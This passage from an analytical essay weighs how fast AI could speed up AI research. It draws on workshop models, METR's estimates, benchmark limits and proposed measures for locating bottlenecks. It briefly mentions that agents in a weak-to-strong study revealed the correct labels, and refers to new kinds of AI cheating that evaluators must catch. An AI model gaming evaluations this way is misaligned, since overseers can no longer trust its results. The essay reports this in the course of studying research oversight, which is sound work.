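In a reply below the article, a reader who thinks a fast acceleration is likely estimated that AI systems able to do all of the engineering would make research only about three times as fast. The larger speedups in *AI 2027* come later, from systems that beat people at the whole job of AI research, including the messy parts. Lambert's objections describe what AI systems couldn't do in 2025. Most of them would no longer apply if a future system had good judgement about data and research directions, so the disagreement is largely about how long such a system would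 take to build.

The participants in the CSET workshop disagreed in similar ways. Toner and colleagues sort their views into four models, each of which has a different implication for evaluation:

| Model | Course of progress | If evaluation is the hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI automates more and more of the work, and each gain speeds up the next | AI soon learns to evaluate well |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but research yields too little to keep capability rising | Results are easy to judge but few are worth keeping |
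| Amdahl's law | AI automates some activities and people remain the limit on others | People continue to do the same evaluation work |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | People move on to evaluation that didn't exist before, such as catching new kinds of cheating |

The last column extends the workshop's discussion, which was about bottlenecks in general. The evidence so far includes examples of both human models. Code review at Anthropic is an old task that became a bottleneck, while finding out how agents revealed the correct labels in the weak-to-strong study was a new task.

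Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome evidence. If AI systems struggle with a task, people who expect fast progress can blame temporary problems with software tools. If AI systems automate many tasks, people who expect slow progress can say those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

### Measurements of overall acceleration

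METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. This estimate is compatible with most of these views, but it doesn't show that acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's inputs weren't fixed. With an exponent of 0.5 for duplicated effort, the reported fourfold gain in productivity would double the pace of progress for a while if it applied to all research effort, but would raise it by only about a quarter if it applied to a third of that effort. Both results are within METR's range, and the first is close to its estimate.

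The assessed speed-up is also far below those in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, but theirs begin only after full automation. In its review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before full automation. One such speed-up would be a doubling of the pace while people still direct the work.

Benchmarks are an imperfect way to measure this. Lambert points out that companies treat well-known benchmarks as training goals and spend up to millions of dollars on data that closely resembles the questions. A company can therefore raise its scores faster by concentrating on what the benchmarks test. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

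Even a valid measure of total progress wouldn't identify the stage that limits it. A laboratory might double its pace because AI removed an engineering bottleneck, then stop accelerating when evaluation became the limit. In the growth-spurt example, progress is about twice as fast as at the start both when the easy process is five times as efficient and when it is ten times as efficient, but at the tenfold point the spurt is ending.

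### Measurements that would show which stage binds

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to track research automation and its effects on progress and oversight. Several could also help to locate the bottleneck, and the last two columns of the table adapt them to that purpose.

| Measure | Likely pattern if compute limits research | Likely pattern if evaluation limits research |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | More time designing experiments to use less compute | More time reviewing AI output and analysing results |
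| How compute is divided between experiments, evaluation, internal agents and customers | Experiments use all the compute they can get | Idle processors, or a shift to screening and repeated tests |
| Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | No particular change | More defects in work that people checked only briefly |
| Compute's share of research spending | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

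Time records would probably be the most useful. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on researchers' screens, with separate categories for reviewing AI output and analysing experiments. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and privacy would be a problem. A company could also spend more time on review because it had become more cautious.

A company could use records of defects to judge whether careful review is worth the time. It would take a random sample of AI-generated code changes and analyses, record how closely a person had reviewed each, and note any faults that appeared later. If careful review found few faults that brief review missed, the company could relax its review policy and gain capacity. Chan and colleagues warn that faults in a research analysis are harder to define than bugs in code and may take a long time to appear.

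Compute's share of spending is easy to calculate but is weak evidence about bottlenecks. It might rise because AI agents are replacing staff, chips have become more expensive, or a laboratory is wasting compute on results that nobody can evaluate.

None of the 14 measures records how long work waits between stages. A laboratory could measure this by recording when each experiment starts running, finishes, receives a verdict and enters the main model. If finished results waited two weeks for a verdict while new experiments waited an hour for processors, evaluation would be the likely bottleneck. Comparing the waits before and after a new AI model arrived would show whether the model had relieved that bottleneck.

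Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers could also be asked about twice the evaluators. A manager who knew the invented laboratory's capacities would answer that doubling compute would add nothing and doubling evaluation capacity would add 67%. Real managers would have to guess, so their answers would be most useful if their laboratories later tested some of them by moving people or processors between teams.

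Toner and colleagues recommend tracking which tasks researchers do as well as how long each task takes. If researchers keep doing the same few tasks while AI takes over the others, this supports the Amdahl's law model. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of hard-to-automate work, it supports the expanding pie model.

A rising count of automated tasks could still be misleading. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI did most of the research but a single human activity held back the rest, progress would hardly accelerate. Automating that activity could then speed up research dramatically but change the count very little. In the earlier example of ten research tasks, automating the last one raised output from 2.6 to 10 times its original level.
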